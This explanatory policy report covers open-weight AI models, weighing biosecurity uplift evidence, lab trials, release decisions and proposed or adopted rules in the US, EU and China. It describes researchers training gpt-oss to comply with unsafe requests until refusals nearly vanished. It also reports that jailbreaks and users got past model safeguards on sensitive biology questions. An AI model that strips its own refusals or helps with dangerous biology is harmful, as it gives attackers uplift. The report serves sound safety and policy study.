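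They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it remained just as capable. They then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser, and compared the result with other models and with human experts:

| Compared with | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (closed) | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others; about equal on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
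| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (open) | About 3–5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
| Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking (open) | Better on one of OpenAI's tests, about level on some others |
| Human experts | Better at some long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology, but would not significantly advance it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the modified model fell short of "High" capability. OpenAI uses that label in biology for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

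OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not retrain the rival models in the same way. But they also used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined group might get more out of the model than they did.

The result is weak evidence about today's best open-weight models. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. A year later, CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. On FrontierScience, a test of olympiad-level physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the newer closed model GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with a margin of error of about three points. These are general science questions, so the scores don't establish that GLM-5.2 would count as "High". But it isn't safe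 to assume that GLM-5.2 would stay below that level just because gpt-oss did.

### What GLM-5.2 will answer

SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, also tested it on biology. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the "dual-use" tasks, which could be used for medicine or to cause harm. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

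Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, arguing that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Delangue's argument also fits software better than biology, because one software repair can be copied to every computer at almost no cost, while someone has to manufacture and administer each dose of a vaccine.

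CAISI asked GLM-5.2 its own set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether a model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless advice would score as badly as one that gave dangerous advice.

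Better refusals would stop only some casual users, because other users could remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It matters more whether the model's answers would help someone who got them.

### Does AI help people do laboratory work?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what the internet alone provides. Early studies found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance. In an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, teams with a language model produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams without one.

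Newer models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, and they answered questions and wrote code rather than handling cells.

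Models may help less with planning an attack. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training wrote plans with or without a model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used one. The researchers confirmed a material benefit for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

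#### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous topics switched off. The tasks used a harmless virus but required skills similar to those needed to make a dangerous one. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

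| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The forecasts came from a survey of 77 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most respondents had expected AI to help far more than it did, and some lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

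AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

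The trial also left out parts of the problem that would make an attacker's work harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They also did the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project.

#### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

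But the models also gave poor advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose materials and a method before they began the physical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) finished. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so up to 41% of those who started the physical work with a workable plan succeeded.

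The 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit, and the original result is weak evidence about the models people can download now.

Others at SecureBio think inexperience is less of a barrier than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks, although diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, but very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

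*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors wants similar trials with teams of experts but warns that these trials will be much harder to run.

### What test scores show

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outscore 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. A few months later, novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's well-posed question, but a beginner may not know what to ask, recognise a bad answer or be able to carry out a good one.

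Scores also depend on how realistic the test is. *LABBench2* (2026) reworked an earlier biology test so that models had to write their own answers and find information in files, and their accuracy fell by 26% to 46%. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories. The best model averaged less than 50 out of 100 in November, and a common mistake by Claude Opus 5.5 was to accept an explanation without running an experiment that could rule out the alternatives.

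Low scores on biology tests used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than experts probably couldn't replace one. Models now beat experts on most of the older tests, so developers can no longer use low scores to rule out danger, though high scores don't by themselves prove that a model is dangerous.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order and who they are. These checks work equally well against someone using Claude, GLM-5.2 or a textbook. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state that has its own laboratories and suppliers.

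Open weights weaken the controls on information, which makes the controls on materials more important. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to weaknesses in two of those controls, DNA screening and American rules on risky research, and describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic found and blocked this use, but no developer could have done so if the scientists had run an open-weight model privately.

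Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak early, whatever caused it. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that surveillance systems need to keep pace with AI. These systems are worth building even if open-weight models add no risk, because natural epidemics will continue. But an early warning only gives people more time to respond, and producing a vaccine may still take most of a year.

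### Deciding when a release can't be undone

Developers of closed models have already had to act without knowing how dangerous their models were. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and said that such assurances might soon be "difficult or impossible". An open-weight developer has to settle the question before release because, unlike a closed developer, it cannot tighten its safeguards later.

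An invented example shows why this matters. Releasing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10 units, but it also causes 500 units of harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can instead wait for a perfectly reliable test and release the model only if it is safe, but the delay reduces the benefits to 8 units.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting |
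|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 5% | −15.0 | 7.6 |

Waiting for the test is better once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.4%, even though the model is almost certainly safe at that threshold. The threshold would be higher for a closed model, because the developer could release it immediately, run the test and, if necessary, withdraw it before most of the harm occurred.

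No real test is perfectly reliable, and no trial could measure a probability as small as 0.4%. The numbers therefore depend partly on judgement, and people who want a particular answer can choose numbers that produce it. By imagining a large enough disaster, they could justify withholding almost anything, including a model that might help a poorly funded laboratory develop a vaccine. This is a good reason to ask for a plausible account of how a release would add to the danger, as in the marginal-risk method, but not to ignore harms that nobody can measure precisely.

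Good evidence also takes a long time to collect. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and developers launched four leading models while it ran. Its author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, but says this works only if developers can reverse their release decisions. One compromise is a staged release like GLM-5.3's, but long enough for the trials to finish.

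Waiting achieves less if another developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without cooperation, small increases in risk from successive releases could add up to a dangerous level, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their gpt-oss study.

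## What rules for open-weight models have been proposed and adopted?

By December 2026, neither the United States, the EU nor China had banned open-weight models. American officials discussed restricting Chinese models in July, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The public debate that followed covered most of the options governments are still considering.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 about ten days before it published the weights on 27 July, so the debate in Washington began before anyone could download the model. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report of 20 July, which said officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. Lawfare mentions harsher options: sanctions, trade restrictions on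 Moonshot AI, and an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue against prohibition, since defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and closed models can fail too. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and they oppose "premature restrictions". Shepard points out that they don't mention China or Moonshot AI.

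By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI were not on the original list but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business.

Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent it out. Meta and Mistral publish such models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Perplexity and Replit can build products on them instead of paying closed developers, which also helps investors in start-ups, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI and Google sell closed models but also publish open ones. Anthropic sells only closed models, so a ban on cheap Chinese rivals would have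 helped it.

Dario Amodei nevertheless opposed a ban in his reply of 27 July, which Anthropic published. He said that a ban would protect American developers from competition but miss the people he worries about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead called for an end to sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures would also suit Anthropic, because the first two would mainly hold back its Chinese competitors and the company already tests its own models.

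### Where the two sides differ

Both sides oppose a general ban and think open weights increase competition and give customers more control. They also agree that governments should deal with unlawful distillation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", a phrase Amodei repeats from the letter.

That last agreement may be limited. The signatories stress that distillation is a normal technique and object only to "unlawful" copying, but training on another model's outputs isn't illegal in itself. How much the two sides agree therefore depends on what Congress decides to prohibit.

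Their clearest disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders benefit more when everyone has a capable model. The signatories say that open models strengthen defence because many teams can find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. Experience with hacking gives each side some support. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate a breach, while GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox. Nobody has measured whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

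They also differ over timing. Amodei wants tests to settle the question before release, while the signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm to actual victims, the approach works better for closed models, because their developers can withdraw them. People would already have copies of an open-weight model by the time anyone demonstrated the harm.

### How the US government cut off Claude Fable 5

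Six weeks before the letter, the US government showed how quickly it could cut people off from a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

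The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal shows such a restriction is hard to sustain when people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the order may also have worked as pressure, since the government got the extra safeguards.

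The government could not have done this to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month. An order to Hugging Face would have stopped downloads from that site, but existing copies would have kept working. Officials worried about a dangerous model may see this as a reason to prefer closed ones, though a German company that lost Fable 5 overnight may now want to keep a model on its own machines. Willison thought the signatories' worry about restrictions on open weights was reasonable after the shutdown.

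### Which risks would each rule reduce?

The proposals differ less in how strict they are than in whom they affect:

| Rule | Main risk it could reduce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | None, though laws against hacking and fraud still apply | Harm that is hard to reverse |
| Ban on American companies using Chinese models | Dependence on Chinese developers, hidden faults in their models | Criminals, who would ignore it |
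| Mandatory testing before release | Publication of a dangerous new ability | Developers outside the law's reach |
| Tiered release | Attacks while defenders are still making repairs | Attacks after the full release |
| Export controls on weights | Foreign access to unpublished models | Files that are already public |
| Export controls on chips | Rival states training more powerful models | Models that already exist |
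| Duties on hosting companies | Misuse by people who rent access | Private machines and uncooperative foreign hosts |

Having no special rules may be the best choice for small models that add little risk, because it avoids the burdens of the other options. It is harder to defend for a model that greatly increases what criminals can do, because laws against hacking punish attackers only after an attack, and only if the police can find them.

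#### Banning Chinese models

The best argument for restricting Chinese models is that companies could come to depend on them. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models could be even harder to remove, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also note that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

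The comparison is weaker for a model that a company already has. Beijing could stop Airbnb from getting the next version of Qwen, but it could not take back the copies that Airbnb's American suppliers already run. Those copies could contain a hidden fault, so the committees' security argument is stronger than their supply argument.

A ban would also need a definition of a Chinese model. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on a version of Kimi, and that Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Most new derivatives on Hugging Face come from Chinese models, so a ban that covered all derivatives of Chinese models would affect many companies that don't know where their models came from. If it covered only the original models, companies could avoid it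 by fine-tuning.

Criminals would not obey the ban. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models American companies may use would not have prevented this. The case is evidence that people misuse Chinese models, but it does not necessarily show that the attacker needed open weights, since DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API.

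#### Testing before release

Testing can help before release, the only stage when a developer can still keep a dangerous model private, but it is hard to decide which models to test. The EU's computation threshold could miss a model like GLM-5.3, which became much better at hacking through post-training. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after noticing the danger.

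The American approach is to measure what a model can do. In June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. Mondaq reports that an earlier plan allowed 90 days, and suggests that companies may feel they have little choice about taking part.

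In August the White House told companies that the US review of frontier models would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Hess (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), the White House had no plans to publish the details. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), citing American media, said the government might still review an exempt model later if its abilities improved sharply.

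The exemption makes little sense as a security measure, because testing before release matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. A lag of about six months doesn't necessarily make American open-weight models safe enough to exempt, because Anthropic already had a model in April that it judged too dangerous for general release.

Mandatory testing could also be challenged in the United States under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Mandatory testing also faces political resistance. Just Security attributes earlier exemptions for open models partly to the backlash against Senate Bill 1047, a Californian proposal to regulate the largest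 models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

#### Tiered release

A law could also require developers to give defenders access to a model before publishing its weights. The June order already envisages something similar for closed models, and the government would help choose the trusted partners. Z.ai chose to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by less than two weeks, but a law could set a longer minimum based on how long repairs usually take.

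Tiered release would work better for hacking than for biology, because a few months of early access would usually be too short to produce a vaccine. If defenders can't counter an ability in a reasonable time, tiered release only postpones the decision about whether to publish the weights at all.

#### Export controls

Khawam argues that developers lose control of their weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still reduce the risk "only at the right chokepoints". Published weights aren't a promising chokepoint, but governments can still control unpublished weights and the chips that people need to run a large model or train a better one. The Biden administration's export rule for model weights applied only to closed models, as Just Security notes, and the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

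Putting a developer on the Entity List would not necessarily stop Americans from using its models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Z.ai is already on the list, yet anyone in the United States can download GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, an American company. The list mainly restricts supplying a company with goods such as chips, rather than downloading from it.

The newest American rule deals with rented chips. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre abroad and train a model there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop developers getting round existing restrictions like this. Since 19 November, operators have needed a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power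 to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also generally requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them.

Chip controls target what Amodei calls his primary concern, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. They can make the next Kimi model harder to train, but they do much less to prevent misuse of the current one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. In August, Just Security argued that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once developers around the world build on released weights.

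They could also have the unwanted effect of giving developers another reason to publish their weights. When a developer lacks the computing power to serve its customers, as Moonshot AI did in July, publishing the weights lets customers abroad run the model on chips that the developer can't get.

#### Duties on hosting companies

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. The argument is most convincing for the largest models, because few criminals own the hardware to run them. These companies could also do much more to prevent misuse, since none of the services that Epoch AI used for its attacks on Firefox blocked the work.

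A law could require hosts, whatever models they offer, to verify customers who want help with exploits, keep records, and warn one another about banned accounts. The executive order that officials reportedly considered in July would instead have made hosts liable for Chinese models, however customers used them. That would have reduced the supply of Chinese models without making hosts look for misuse of American ones.

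Stricter hosts would also block some defenders, as closed developers already do. A determined criminal could buy hardware or find a host abroad, so hosting rules would deter people with little money or patience more than governments and organised gangs. The rules would have no effect on small models that run on a laptop.

### Why national rules have limited reach

If Congress banned Kimi K3, American websites would remove it and most American companies would stop using it, because they have auditors and can be sued. But copies on foreign servers and private hard drives would still work. Licence terms have the same weakness. Meta's terms for Llama 4 deny people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, but someone there can still get the files.

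Required testing has a different problem, because a single exempt developer can publish what all the others have withheld. Suppose four developers will build models with the same dangerous ability, in January, March, June and December. If all four models have to pass a test before release, none is published. If the June developer is exempt, anyone can download a model with that ability in June. Defenders still have five months longer than they would have had without testing, which may be enough time to fix a security flaw in a browser but not to prepare for a pandemic.

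Governments can test some foreign models without any agreement from the developer's government, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. The institutes could warn people about the model but could not delay its release. A developer could also publish the weights on the day it announces a model, leaving no time for outside tests before release.

Mandatory testing would therefore need China's support to be effective, as Amodei acknowledges. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has not ruled this out. In a speech in July he encouraged open source but also called for "security and controllability". Chinese policy documents regularly demand both development and security, and the government hasn't decided how to balance them for open weights, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Webster therefore thinks some commentators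 were wrong to take Xi's encouragement of open source as a promise of unrestricted releases.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority, which it could do alone. Good American models could reduce companies' dependence on Chinese ones, and their safety methods might spread to developers elsewhere. But someone planning an attack can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a safer alternative would protect mainly the people who use it.

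### The United States, the EU and China in December 2026

| | Binding rules | Voluntary schemes and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls on advanced chips, including remote access since 19 November | Voluntary review that exempts American open-weight models; proposals to disclose or restrict use of Chinese models |
| EU | AI Act, with safety duties for models that pose systemic risk, whether open or closed | Possible change to the computation threshold |
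| China | Regulation of generative AI, in force since 2023 | Possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models |

Despite much discussion, the United States has done little to regulate Chinese open-weight models. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any of their developers on the Entity List over distillation. In November, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Officials were discussing a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

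Such a rule would give customers useful information without forcing companies to replace a model that works, but customers would not learn whether the model was safe. Airbnb says it mostly uses American models and keeps its data separate from the Chinese ones, and a one-line notice on a website would leave out those details.

Congress has mostly produced proposals too. The House committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their chairmen also want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). Another proposal, a bill,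 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

The EU has the most extensive binding rules of the three, and the Commission can now enforce them with fines. The safety duties apply to foreign providers that place a model on the EU market, but they may be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Europe. Restricting sales there also does little to limit the use of a model that people can download for free.

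China's 2023 regulation covers generative AI services offered to the public in China and requires the state to treat development and security as equally important. It doesn't stop developers from publishing weights for people abroad. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, in November, so the model was available abroad despite any limits Beijing has considered.
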